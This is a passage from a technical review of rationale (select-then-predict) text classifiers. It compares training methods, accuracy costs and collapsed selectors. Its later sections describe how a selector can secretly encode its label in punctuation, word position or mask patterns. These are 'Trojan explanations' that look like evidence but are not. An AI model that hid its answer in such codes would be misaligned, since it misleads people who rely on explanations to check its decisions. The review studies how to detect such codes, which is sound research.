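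Lei and colleagues report in a chart that the rationale model's error in predicting ratings comes close to the full-text model's 0.0087 when it keeps only a few words. They also tested the method on AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions, where the model ranks 20 candidate questions by similarity to a given one. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions are ranked closer to the top. With 11.6% of the words, the rationale model scored 54.6, compared with 53.0 for a model that read the whole body of each question and 60.0 for one that read only the title. The selector could apparently choose words from the title too, and there is no score for a model that read title and body together, so the gain over the body-only model doesn't show that predicting from rationales improves accuracy.

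Yu and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy more clearly. They turned the appearance ratings into positive and negative labels and trained their own version of the 2016 method with recurrent networks. The full-text model was 87.59% accurate. The rationale model was 82.05% accurate with 10% of the words, a loss of 5.5 points, and 83.88% accurate with 20%, a loss of 3.7 points. On a dataset of only the appearance sentences, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.4% with rationales averaging eight words.

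They suspect that training is harder with labels than with ratings because ratings give finer feedback. In their tests, when the selector kept 10% of the text, 90.1% of the selected words were correct if the model learned from ratings and 86.1% if it learned from labels. To make training more stable, they based the selector's reward on accuracy, which is bounded, rather than on the loss.

### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator

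The score-function estimator uses only the total loss for a mask. Backpropagation through the predictor could give a separate derivative for every word if there were a smooth path from the loss back to the selector's probabilities. Jang and colleagues create such a path by drawing the random noise from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on those probabilities.

They begin with an exact method of sampling. To choose between "keep" and "drop", take the logarithm of each probability, add independent random noise from a distribution called the Gumbel, and pick the option with the larger sum. Each option then wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Once the program has drawn the noise, the outcome is a fixed function of the probabilities, but picking the larger sum is still an abrupt choice. Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, which for two options gives a soft gate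 between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid((log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ).

Here g₁ and g₀ are the two noise values, and the temperature τ sets how sharp the gate is. Suppose p is 0.6, so its log-odds are about 0.4, and the noise difference is −1.2, which gives a sum of −0.8. At τ = 1 the gate is 0.31, and at τ = 0.1 it is 0.0003, almost exactly 0, which means "drop".

The sharper gate has a less useful gradient. The slope of s with respect to the log-odds is s(1 − s)/τ, which is 0.21 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, most draws therefore give the selector almost no gradient, while the few near the threshold give a slope of up to 2.5, so the estimate is noisy. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but for a model that uses partly selected words instead of whole ones. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

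A soft gate also spoils the rationale. A predictor that receives "superb" at 31% of its normal strength can still recognise the word. The straight-through version avoids this by using a hard gate on the way forward and the soft one on the way back. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) gives the formula for on/off gates:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]ₛₜₒₚ + s.

Backpropagation treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant. b is exactly 0 or 1, so the predictor receives whole words, but the derivative of b is that of s. The gradient is biased because it corresponds to a soft mask that the predictor never received.

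Jang and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, so their paper has no full-text comparison. The size of the straight-through version's advantage depended on the task. With on/off variables, its loss was 59.3 against 72.0 for the score-function estimator when the network completed half-visible digits, but 111.5 against 112.2 when it learned to generate digits.

Researchers soon applied the method to rationale models. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) used the Gumbel trick in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* to train a selector like the 2016 one, aiming for fast and stable convergence. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses the straight-through version.

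*SIMPLE* (2022) provides a gradient estimator for choosing exactly k words, which removes the need for a length penalty. Its beer-review comparison omits the plain straight-through estimator because earlier work had found that straight-through did badly there. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reduces the variance of ReinMax, another estimator for discrete choices, to slightly above that of straight-through. It measures variance on autoencoders with discrete codes, not on rationale models.

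### HardKuma and a target length

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, use a random gate that can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still passes gradients. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two positive parameters, a and b. The selector outputs a and b for every word, and the gate takes three steps from there:

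- Draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
- Stretch k to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, by t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
- Clip the result, so that h = 0 if t is negative, h = 1 if t is above 1, and h = t otherwise.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so the gate is 0 and removes the word. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the gates are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest are in between. All the randomness is in u, so backpropagation can run through the formulas to a and b. But a clipped gate has a slope of zero, so the selector gets no gradient from the prediction error for that word on that draw.

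The probability that a gate is exactly zero also has a simple formula, and this makes it possible to control the length. Adding up the probabilities of non-zero gates gives the expected number of kept words as a smooth function of the selector's parameters. Bastings and colleagues then train with a Lagrangian constraint:

max over λ, min over the networks: prediction loss + λ (expected share kept − target share).

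The designer chooses what share of the text the selector should keep, and the program finds the penalty weight, λ, that achieves it. λ rises if the selector keeps too much text and falls if it keeps too little. With the binary masks of the 2016 method, the same approach made training unstable, and some models kept every word.

On SST with five sentiment classes, from very negative to very positive, the full-text recurrent network was 47.4% accurate, give or take 0.8 points. HardKuma reached 45.84% with about 40% of the text, a loss of 1.6 points. A reimplementation of the 2016 model, which uses the score-function estimator, reached 42.22%, a loss of 5.2 points. Most work on SST keeps only 20% of the text, and HardKuma was less accurate when it kept less.

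On the beer reviews, HardKuma had a smaller error than the 2016 model when rationales were short. The two models' errors converged as they kept more text, but the full-text model still had the lowest error. HardKuma's rationales for appearance had a precision of 98.1% and used 13% of the words.

The guarantee needs a small qualification. At test time, each gate takes the most likely of three outcomes (0, 1 or something in between), and in the last case the predictor receives the word with a fractional weight. A reader who sees only which words the selector kept doesn't see these weights.

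### Selection without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the randomness altogether. Their selector gives each word a score sₜ, and an optimisation step inside the network turns the scores into a mask. It finds the values of mₜ between 0 and 1 that maximise

Σ sₜmₜ + r Σ mₜmₜ₊₁ − ½ Σ mₜ²,

while the total Σ mₜ stays within the length budget B. The bonus r rewards keeping neighbouring words. Without the squared term the best mask would jump abruptly from one set of words to another as the scores changed. With it the mask changes gradually, so it has an exact gradient, and many of its entries are still exactly zero.

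In the "a superb film" example, with scores of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.9, a budget of one word and no bonus, the best mask is (0, 0.8, 0.2). If the score of "superb" rises by 0.1, the mask becomes (0, 0.85, 0.15). The same scores always produce the same mask, so the selector's gradient has no sampling noise. The predictor still receives fractions of words during training. Guerreiro and Martins limit this by dividing the scores by a small temperature. A temperature of 0.1 already gives (0, 1, 0) in this example, and they use 0.001 at test time. The algorithm is slower than the other methods because it works through the text one word at a time, tracking how much of the budget it has used. An epoch on IMDB, a set of film reviews, took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for the others.

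Guerreiro and Martins also retrained the older methods with the same recurrent backbone. The table gives the mean macro F1 over five random seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The Hotels dataset contains hotel reviews labelled for location.

| Method | SST, 20% | AG News, 20% | IMDB, 20% | Hotels, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .83 (.82–.83) | .93 (.93–.93) | .90 (.90–.90) | .87 (.86–.88) |
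| Score function | .76 (.71–.80) | .92 (.92–.92) | .84 (.72–.88) | .66 (.62–.69) |
| Score function with baseline | .78 (.76–.80) | .92 (.92–.93) | .82 (.72–.88) | .56 (.34–.64) |
| Gumbel-softmax | .70 (.67–.72) | .78 (.73–.84) | .74 (.71–.78) | .83 (.73–.92) |
| HardKuma | .80 (.80–.81) | .90 (.87–.88) | .87 (.90–.91) | .90 (.88–.92) |
| SPECTRA | .80 (.79–.81) | .92 (.92–.93) | .90 (.89–.90) | .91 (.90–.92) |

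The score-function and Gumbel models kept their highest-scoring words up to the stated length. HardKuma has no fixed length and kept less text, averaging 15% on SST and 3% on IMDB. Its reported means for AG News and IMDB fall outside the reported ranges, so those two entries must contain errors.

SPECTRA is 3 points less accurate than the full-text model on SST and 1 point less accurate on AG News. It matches the full-text model on IMDB and beats it by 4 points on Hotels. Hotel reviews cover much besides location, so removing the text on other topics may have helped, but the test set has only 200 reviews. The full-text model scores 0.83 on SST, compared with the 0.90 that Jain and colleagues report for BERT, so these results don't show how much accuracy a stronger predictor would lose.

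Guerreiro and Martins varied how much of the text their model, SPECTRA, could select, with one run per setting. On SST, it scored 0.80 with 10% of the text, 0.73 with 5% and 0.58 with 2%, which is less than one word of an average sentence. On IMDB, where the reviews are much longer, it scored 0.89 even with 2%.

They also applied the method to pairs of sentences, where the selector chooses links between the words of the two sentences. The predictor received information about one sentence only through its links to the other. With at most one link per word, macro F1 on SNLI was 0.85, against 0.86 for the unrestricted model. With at most four links in total, it was 0.82. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, a limit of six links lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.68.

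### Unstable runs and collapsed rationales

A single measurement of the accuracy cost is more reliable with some estimators than with others. On IMDB, the score-function model lost 2 to 18 points depending on the random seed. On Hotels, one run scored 0.34, close to the 0.33 a classifier gets by giving every review the same label when the two labels are equally common. Adding a baseline didn't reliably help, though in theory it should. HardKuma and SPECTRA varied by only 1 to 4 points where the figures are usable.

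In the experiments on sentence pairs, a model that sampled its links with Gumbel noise varied no more than the deterministic ones and scored 0.85 on SNLI, so the noise alone can't explain the Gumbel model's poor results on single texts. Guerreiro and Martins found the model hard to tune there, and imperfect tuning may account for some of the poor results.

HardKuma's results also depend on tuning, even though its Lagrangian constraint sets the penalty weight automatically. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and got 0.80 on SST, whereas Jain and colleagues ran it on BERT without a hyperparameter search and got about 0.60. Training usually stops when the validation score no longer improves, but the share of text that HardKuma keeps changes during training, and this stopping rule often favoured models that kept nearly all the text. Guerreiro and Martins had to train it for the full number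 of epochs instead.

Badly balanced penalties can make a selector collapse into keeping either no words or the whole text. Early in training, the predictor can't yet use any words well, so dropping them all may give the lowest loss. Once the probability of keeping a word has fallen to 0.001, the word appears in only about one in a thousand sampled masks, so the score-function estimator provides almost no information about whether keeping it would help. If the penalties are too weak, the selector keeps the whole text because each extra word helps a little. Jain and colleagues saw the 2016 method end up at these extremes, as did Guerreiro and Martins.

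Deterministic training alone doesn't prevent collapse. Guerreiro and Martins also tested fusedmax, a form of attention that sets some words' weights to exactly zero and favours unbroken spans but has no length budget. On SST it scored 0.81, but it kept between 14% and 100% of the sentence depending on the seed, and a run that kept 100% was a full-text model. SPECTRA avoids this because its budget is a hard limit.

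A selector that keeps no text can be harder to notice. On the beer reviews, HardKuma's average share of kept text ranged from 0 to 17% across seeds, and its rationale F1 ranged from 0 to 0.90. Yet its squared error never exceeded 0.020, compared with 0.019 for the full-text model. A model can apparently come within 0.001 of the full-text error on this dataset with no rationale, so the small increase in error is not evidence that the selector found the right words.

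To compare collapsed models with the others, both groups of researchers cut the rationales to a fixed length at test time. A predictor that was trained on nearly whole texts must then predict from a fifth of the words. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to the score-function method probably comes from this mismatch. Even with better gradients, the predictor can adapt to the poor words that an untrained selector happens to pick, which leaves the selector little to gain from picking better ones. This problem is known as interlocking.

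## Training the selector and predictor separately

Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), avoids interlocking by finishing the selector before the predictor starts to train. Like the joint methods, it needs labels but no human highlights. No gradient has to pass through the mask, so ordinary backpropagation can train every part.

### How FRESH works

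The first step is to train a normal classifier on the full texts. This classifier serves only to score each word's importance. Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of score. The gradient score measures how much a slight change to a word's vector would change the classifier's output. The attention score uses the attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when a transformer layer updates a vector. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text and classifies from the marker's vector, so a word's attention score is its weight in the second-to-last layer's update of that vector.

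The second step turns the scores into a rationale of k words. In the invented film review from the first section, suppose the attention scores are 0.30 for "superb", 0.20 for "smiling", 0.15 for "drags", 0.11 for "leads" and 0.02 for each of the other twelve words. With k = 3, the three highest-scoring words are "superb", "smiling" and "drags". The highest-scoring span of three consecutive words is "leads are superb", with a total of 0.43.

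In the third step, a new predictor trains on these fragments and the original labels, and it never receives a full text. For a new review, the first classifier scores the words, the same rule keeps k of them, and the predictor outputs a label based on those k words.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. Attention weights are a doubtful guide to what a transformer relied on, because the vectors they mix already contain information from other words. Suppose the first classifier's output depended on "smiling" but its attention weights were highest on "superb". Presenting "superb" as the reason for that classifier's prediction would be wrong. But FRESH discards that prediction and passes "superb" to a new predictor, which sees no other words. A bad scoring method makes FRESH less accurate but doesn't break the guarantee.

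The guarantee doesn't rule out label leakage, because the first classifier has processed the whole review and trained on the labels. If its attention fell on punctuation in negative reviews and on adjectives in positive ones, the new predictor would learn to label a rationale full of commas "negative". Separate training removes the incentive to develop such a code, since the first classifier gets no feedback from the predictor, but a code can still arise by accident.

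### Accuracy compared with joint training

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the full-text model and with BERT-based versions of two joint methods, HardKuma and the 2016 method of Lei and colleagues. They set the length budget to the average share of text that people had highlighted, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or to 20% for datasets without human highlights. The table gives the mean macro F1 across random seeds.

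| Model | SST, 20% | AG News, 20% | Evidence Inference, 10% | Movies, 30% | MultiRC, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .90 | .94 | .73 | .95 | .68 |
| FRESH, attention, single words | .81 | .91 | .66 | .94 | .63 |
| FRESH, attention, span | .81 | .88 | .68 | .93 | .63 |
| FRESH, gradients, single words | .68 | .86 | .62 | .93 | .66 |
| FRESH, gradients, span | .70 | .85 | .67 | .94 | .67 |
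| 2016 method, single words | .74 | .92 | .47 | .87 | .64 |
| 2016 method, span | .71 | .87 | .53 | .83 | .62 |
| HardKuma, single words | .59 | .72 | .50 | – | .44 |
| HardKuma, span | .60 | .77 | .45 | – | .41 |

The best of the four FRESH variants on each dataset scores 0.81, 0.91, 0.68, 0.94 and 0.67. These scores are 9, 3, 5, 1 and 1 points below those with the full text, an average loss of 3.8. This average is optimistic because it uses test scores to choose the variant for each dataset. The variant that does best across all five datasets, attention with single words, loses 9, 3, 7, 1 and 5 points, an average of 5.0.

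FRESH beats the better version of the 2016 method by 7 points on SST, 15 on Evidence Inference, 7 on Movies and 3 on MultiRC. On AG News the 2016 method is a point ahead, at 0.92. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint methods, because Jain and colleagues cut the joint methods' rationales to the fixed length only at test time and ran HardKuma without a hyperparameter search. The 2016 method got 20 trials per search and needed a new search for each rationale length. FRESH adds no settings that need tuning, which is a practical argument for using it.

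On SST, the joint method's runs ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while those of FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. So in at least one joint run, a BERT predictor scored higher than it did with any FRESH rationales of the same length. Either FRESH misses useful words, in which case some of its 9-point loss is avoidable, or the joint selector was signalling the label through its choice of words. The scores are consistent with both explanations. FRESH was less stable on Evidence Inference, where its best variant ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across seeds, so the 5-point loss there is approximate.

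The scoring method can matter more than the restriction to a rationale. On SST, attention scored 0.81 and the best gradient variant scored 0.70. That 11-point gap is larger than the 9-point gap between attention and the full text. Attention also led on AG News, 0.91 to 0.86, but gradients led on MultiRC, 0.67 to 0.63, and the two tied on Movies. Jain and colleagues offer no rule for predicting which method will score higher, so a designer has to try both on validation data. FRESH accepts any method that assigns scores to words, and later researchers have tried others.

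Jain and colleagues also let texts share a budget, so that some could have longer rationales than others as long as the total length stayed the same. For rationales made of single words, this changed the average score by at most 1.4 points in either direction. For spans, it lowered the score by 4.3 points on AG News with gradients and by about 2 on Movies.

### How many words the predictor gets

A 20% budget keeps far fewer words from a sentence than from a long review. The size of a typical rationale is the average text length in Jain and colleagues' data multiplied by the share kept.

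| Dataset | Average length | Share kept | Words kept | Loss of the best FRESH variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 3 | 9 points |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 6 | 3 points |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 35 | 5 points |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 59 | 1 point |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | 218 | 1 point |

The loss is largest with the shortest rationales and smallest with the two longest, so length probably explains part of the pattern. SPECTRA's steep drop on SST at the smallest budgets supports this. But the five datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't establish it, and AG News doesn't fit. The loss there with six-word rationales is smaller than the loss on Evidence Inference with 35-word ones. A news item's topic often shows in one or two words, such as the name of a sport. To judge a clinical trial, the predictor needs the result for a particular outcome and a particular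 pair of treatments. The length of that evidence also varies, since people marked 10% of an abstract on average but 54% in one training example.

The Movies budget is generous because its 30% figure comes from the test reviews, which have exhaustive highlights. A budget based on the 9% marked in the training reviews, rounded to 10%, would have allowed about 73 words instead of 218, and the accuracy loss might well have been larger.

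On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the predictor also receives the full question. The comparison doesn't include a predictor given only the question and candidate answer, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.67 on MultiRC depends on the rationale.

### Testing the rationales on people

Jain and colleagues also tested the models' rationales with people, in the same experiment that produced the figures for random passages in the first section. They showed crowd workers the rationales for 100 test examples each from Movies and MultiRC. Three workers chose a label for each example, and the majority vote counted as the answer. Workers also rated how easy each rationale was to read, from 1 to 5.

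| Rationale | Movies, accuracy | MultiRC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, span | 92% | 69% |
| FRESH, single words | 87% | 65% |
| 2016 method, span | 88% | 57% |
| 2016 method, single words | 84% | 66% |
| Random span | 84% | 65% |
| Random single words | 65% | 58% |

On Movies, people did 8 points better with FRESH's spans than with random spans. The difference was 22 points with scattered words, which is better evidence that the scores pick out the words that carry sentiment. They rated the spans easier to read than the scattered words, at 3.88 to 3.63 on Movies and 3.68 to 2.50 on MultiRC.

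The MultiRC result is less encouraging. People answered only four more questions in a hundred correctly with FRESH's spans than with random spans, too few to rule out chance. They did far better with the human highlights, so the evidence was in the text and FRESH mostly didn't select it. Yet the FRESH predictor was only a point behind the full-text model. The most likely explanation is that full-text BERT wasn't using the evidence either, as Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych's results on the same dataset suggested. The loss of accuracy is small here because the baseline is poor, and the rationale doesn't give a person much reason to believe the answer.

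### Training the selector on human highlights

FRESH can use human highlights if a trained network replaces the fixed rule for keeping words. The network learns from the first classifier's choices, human choices, or a mixture of the two to mark each word as "keep" or "drop". Imitating the first classifier alone didn't improve the results. Jain and colleagues then added human highlights for 20%, 50% or all of the training examples. On Evidence Inference, this raised FRESH's score slightly and the 2016 method's considerably, though the 2016 method's score still varied a lot between seeds. It didn't help either method on MultiRC.

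When Glockner and colleagues added human highlights to the training of their single-sentence model, its agreement with people improved more than its accuracy, as in the ERASER experiments. Rationale F1 rose from 20.9 to 45.0 on MultiRC and from 73.7 to 85.1 on FEVER. Macro F1 for the labels rose by 2.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER, no more than the variation between seeds.

In a supervised pipeline, the selector learns from human highlights first, and the predictor is trained afterwards. DeYoung and colleagues tested a BERT pipeline on ERASER, training its predictor on human highlights but testing it on the selector's. On e-SNLI it scored 0.733, against 0.960 for the full-text model. The mismatch between training and test highlights probably explains much of that loss, and the e-SNLI annotation rules make it worse. Highlights in the second sentence alone usually mean "neutral", so a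 predictor trained on human highlights can learn to infer the label from their position. This stops working when the highlights come from a selector that doesn't know the label.

Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, present a pipeline called ExPred that avoids this mismatch. Its first network is a BERT model with two outputs, the label and a keep-or-drop decision for each word. Its training loss is

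L = L(label) + λ L(highlights),

where λ sets how much the human highlights count. Most words are not highlighted, so the second term gives extra weight to those that are. A second BERT model then trains on the first network's selections, with full stops in place of the dropped words. It trains only on examples that the first network had labelled correctly, but at test time it has to label all of them. The table gives macro F1.

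| Model | Movies | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .894 | .916 | .708 |
| ExPred | .915 | .894 | .698 |
| ExPred, selector trained on highlights only | .814 | .795 | .725 |
| Human highlights as the only input | .899 | .921 | .759 |

ExPred scores 2.2 points below the full-text baseline on FEVER and 1.0 below it on MultiRC, with rationales about as long as the human ones (45 and 56 words). On Movies it beats the baseline by 2.1 points, but that is a difference of only about four reviews, and the baseline is weak. Zhang and colleagues cut every input at 512 tokens, and the average review is longer than that. Jain and colleagues' full-text model, which processed whole reviews, scored 0.95.

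Training the selector on the label as well as the highlights raised the score by about 10 points on Movies and FEVER. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a selector needs to learn the task to find the words that matter for it. On FEVER, the selector trained on both recovered more of the human highlights, 91% against 82%. But the same network predicts the label and chooses the words, so the selector could also be passing its answer to the predictor through the words it chooses. Discarding the training examples that the selector got wrong would make this signal perfectly reliable for the predictor. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether this happens. On MultiRC, the selector trained only on highlights did better, which is hard to explain under either interpretation.

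A supervised selector can do more harm by leaving out useful words than by including irrelevant ones. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested a BERT model trained on full texts from MultiRC. Its accuracy was 74% when it was given the human highlights and 68% when it was given the full text. This advantage disappeared when they randomly removed about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model needed more than 90% of the highlighted words to match its accuracy with the full text. Training a selector to match human highlights word for word penalises both errors equally, so Carton and colleagues recommend training it to favour keeping too many words over too few. About a quarter of the MultiRC highlights were no use to the model, which answered incorrectly from them.

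Highlights are also expensive. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, used 96,679 short passages that specialists had marked in cancer pathology reports as extra training examples for a classifier of full reports. This raised accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 0.903. Their classifiers read whole reports at test time, so the result doesn't measure how much highlights help a rationale model, but it is relevant to deciding how to spend an annotation budget. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* avoids the expense by training its sentence selector on labels that another model produced.

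### Sentences that need their context

In scientific fact-checking, a model decides whether a research paper's abstract supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) compares a model that reads the whole abstract with a supervised pipeline that selects sentences first. Both use Longformer, a transformer for long texts. The paper also tests a hybrid whose predictor was trained on whole abstracts but received only selected sentences at test time. The scores are F1 for identifying abstracts that support or refute a claim.

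| Model | HealthVer | COVIDFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full abstract | 77.6 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Pipeline, predictor trained on selected sentences | 78.4 | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| Hybrid, predictor trained on full abstracts | 70.6 | 73.3 | 60.3 |

The pipeline loses almost nothing on any of the three datasets, while the hybrid loses 4 to 12 points. Most of the loss from cutting the text therefore disappears when the predictor trains on fragments, as it does in FRESH and ExPred.

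The pipeline did much worse without training claims from the target dataset. It scored 3.2 on HealthVer, against 30.7 for the full-abstract model, and 22.5 on SciFact, against 46.7. The full-abstract model can learn from papers that have only a label for the whole abstract. The pipeline also needs marked sentences, and Wadden and colleagues had to generate some of these by picking the sentences most similar to the claim. When they tested this rule on abstracts with human highlights, its top choice was correct less than half the time.

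The models also reached their answers differently, even though their scores were nearly equal with full training data. HealthVer includes the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The sentence that refutes it reports no evidence for discouraging ibuprofen use, but only the rest of the abstract makes clear that this is about COVID-19. Wadden and colleagues had an annotator sort 128 pairs of claims and abstracts from SciFact by whether the marked sentences justified the label on their own. The sentences were enough in 82 pairs and needed their context in the other 46.

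The pipeline's F1 was 90.7 on the first group and 70.0 on the second. The hybrid's F1 fell from 68.7 to 23.1, mostly because it answered that there wasn't enough information, which was reasonable given the sentences it had. Wadden and colleagues conclude that the pipeline had learned to predict from insufficient evidence. On the 46 pairs where the marked sentences didn't justify the label, the pipeline was only 2.7 points behind the model given the whole abstract.

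## Finding out whether a rationale is degenerate

A select-then-predict model can match the accuracy of its full-text baseline even when its rationales contain no evidence for the label. A model that loses no accuracy may therefore have degenerate rationales, so researchers have to find out what information the predictor is using.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose the selector of a film-review model has in effect become a classifier. It reads the whole review and gets the sentiment right 90% of the time, as often as the full-text model does. It then keeps one full stop if its answer is positive and one comma if it is negative, rather than words that support the answer. It judges the review of the dragging plot and the superb leads to be positive, so the rationale is a single full stop.

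The predictor trains on these rationales and the correct labels. Out of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, the selector keeps a full stop from 450 positive and 50 negative reviews, and a comma from the rest. The predictor therefore learns to output "positive" when it receives a full stop and "negative" when it receives a comma. The finished model is right 90% of the time, so its accuracy cost is zero. The rationale is faithful by construction, but it doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative.

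The usual training goal favours this outcome. With two equally common labels, uncertainty about the label starts at 1 bit. The punctuation mark reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the rationale supplies 0.53 bits. A different selector might keep words such as "superb" and "smiling", from which the predictor is right 85% of the time. Its rationales supply only 0.39 bits if the errors fall evenly on both labels. A penalty on length also favours the single mark.

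A tighter length budget doesn't prevent the choice of words from encoding the label. Choosing one word out of n can convey up to log₂(n) bits, whatever the word means. That is 4 bits for a 16-word review and about 7 for a 145-word one, while a binary label needs only one bit and the four topics of AG News need two. Choosing three words out of 16 allows 560 combinations, or about 9 bits.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a version of this for jointly trained models with a penalty that grows with each selected feature (a word or a pixel). If the input fully determines the label and there are no more labels than features, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector classifies the input and encodes the label in the position of the feature it selects. If the input leaves some doubt about the label, the selector can also encode its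 confidence, because a long input has far more possible combinations of features than there are labels.

They also demonstrated this by training an existing joint method, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from one selected pixel per image. It was 96.0% accurate. A single pixel is either light or dark and can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's position.

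### Collapse, leakage and correlated words

A selector that has collapsed into keeping the whole text or none of it is usually easy to detect from the share of words it keeps, but the average share can hide the problem. For example, a selector that keeps one review in five whole and drops the other four has an average share of 20%. If the reviews it keeps are mostly positive, its choice of which reviews to keep also signals the label.

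Label leakage through selection takes more varied forms. Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale with a hidden code a Trojan explanation and describe three ways of building one. The selector can encode the label in the pattern of the mask, for example by keeping words from the beginning of a positive text and the end of a negative one. It can also encode the label in some arbitrary property of the selected words, such as punctuation or the number of capital letters. Finally, it can provide evidence for only one label, so that the predictor outputs the other by default when that evidence is missing. This default code is the hardest to judge, because a lack of evidence is sometimes the proper reason for a label, as with the Wikipedia comments labelled "no attack".

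A selector can also leak part of a decision. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and then pass on only the heart images or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer how to interpret the images from which kind it receives. The rationale never includes troponin, even though it mattered for every patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that a joint objective with a length penalty favors selectors that omit such features.

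Words that merely correlate with the label are a different problem, because the correlation is already in the data. People who praise a beer's smell often praise its taste too, so a selector for the taste rating may keep words about smell. According to Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the original BeerAdvocate data contains many misleading correlations, and they use a version that Lei and colleagues had cleaned. A rationale about smell is poor evidence for a taste rating, but it correctly shows that the model predicts taste from smell, so a developer can see the mistake and correct it. The full stop in the punctuation example doesn't help a developer in this way, because its only connection with sentiment is the one the selector created.

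### What a reader takes a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg's main argument concerns the reader. They describe three reasons for wanting highlights, all of which depend on what the reader believes the highlight to be. Someone may want to dispute a decision, a developer may want to know whether the model made an error by using the wrong words or by misinterpreting the right ones, and a user who doesn't know the correct answer may want to decide how much to trust the model.

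They think a reader will understand a highlight either as a summary, meaning that the model first picked out the important parts and then decided from those alone, or as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and then marked the text that supports its decision. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither. The evidence reading is ruled out because these models are designed to select before predicting. But a selector trained on the labels may settle on a label first and choose words to match, and then the highlight isn't a summary either.

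Their example is an Amazon review of a book holder. The reviewer finds it nice, strong and sturdy, but also too expensive, and its clamps tend to fall off. Two imaginary models label the review positive. One gives the single word "nice" as its rationale, and the other gives a longer selection that works as a summary. Suppose a user objects that the product's sturdiness shouldn't have counted. The first rationale doesn't show whether it did, because the selector may have relied on "sturdy" and then selected only "nice". The same could happen with the longer rationale, even though it looks safer, because nothing in the design prevents it.

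Jacovi and Goldberg argue persuasively for the two readings, but they relied on reasoning and did not survey readers. One claim on their list, that the marked text is sufficient for making the decision, is literally true of the predictor, which had no other input. It misleads only readers who assume the text was sufficient because of what its words mean.

They also tested whether real models produce masks that could carry a code. They trained a recurrent network to guess a model's prediction from its mask, without any words. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent.

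| Source of the masks | SST | AG News | IMDB | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 2016 method | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 |

Most masks carry some information about the prediction. On the first three datasets, the jointly trained models' masks carry more than those of FRESH, whose selector gets no feedback from the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the predictors use that information. The masks may also be informative for harmless reasons. A mask is as long as its text, and news items on different topics may differ in length, while reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places.

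In a second test, a small classifier tried to guess the model's prediction using only the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On AG News it was right 46.8% of the time for the 2016 method, 47.7% for HardKuma and 43.3% for FRESH. The same counts from the full text gave 41.4%, so punctuation is somewhat informative about the topic even without a selector, but it is odd that part of the text was more informative than all of it. On IMDB the figure for the 2016 method was 57.8%, against 51.2% from the full text. These numbers are far below the accuracy of the models themselves, so simple punctuation codes can explain only a small part of that accuracy.

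Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model can't avoid the problem by producing rationales that look more like human ones. A model trained to be convincing will also give convincing rationales for its wrong predictions, and the user wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it.

### A selector that no one can inspect

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case with a simple model. An ordinary classifier, trained on full texts, labels each text as positive or negative. A rule then keeps the first word of the text if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the label from those words. The resulting select-then-predict model is as accurate and as opaque as the full-text classifier.

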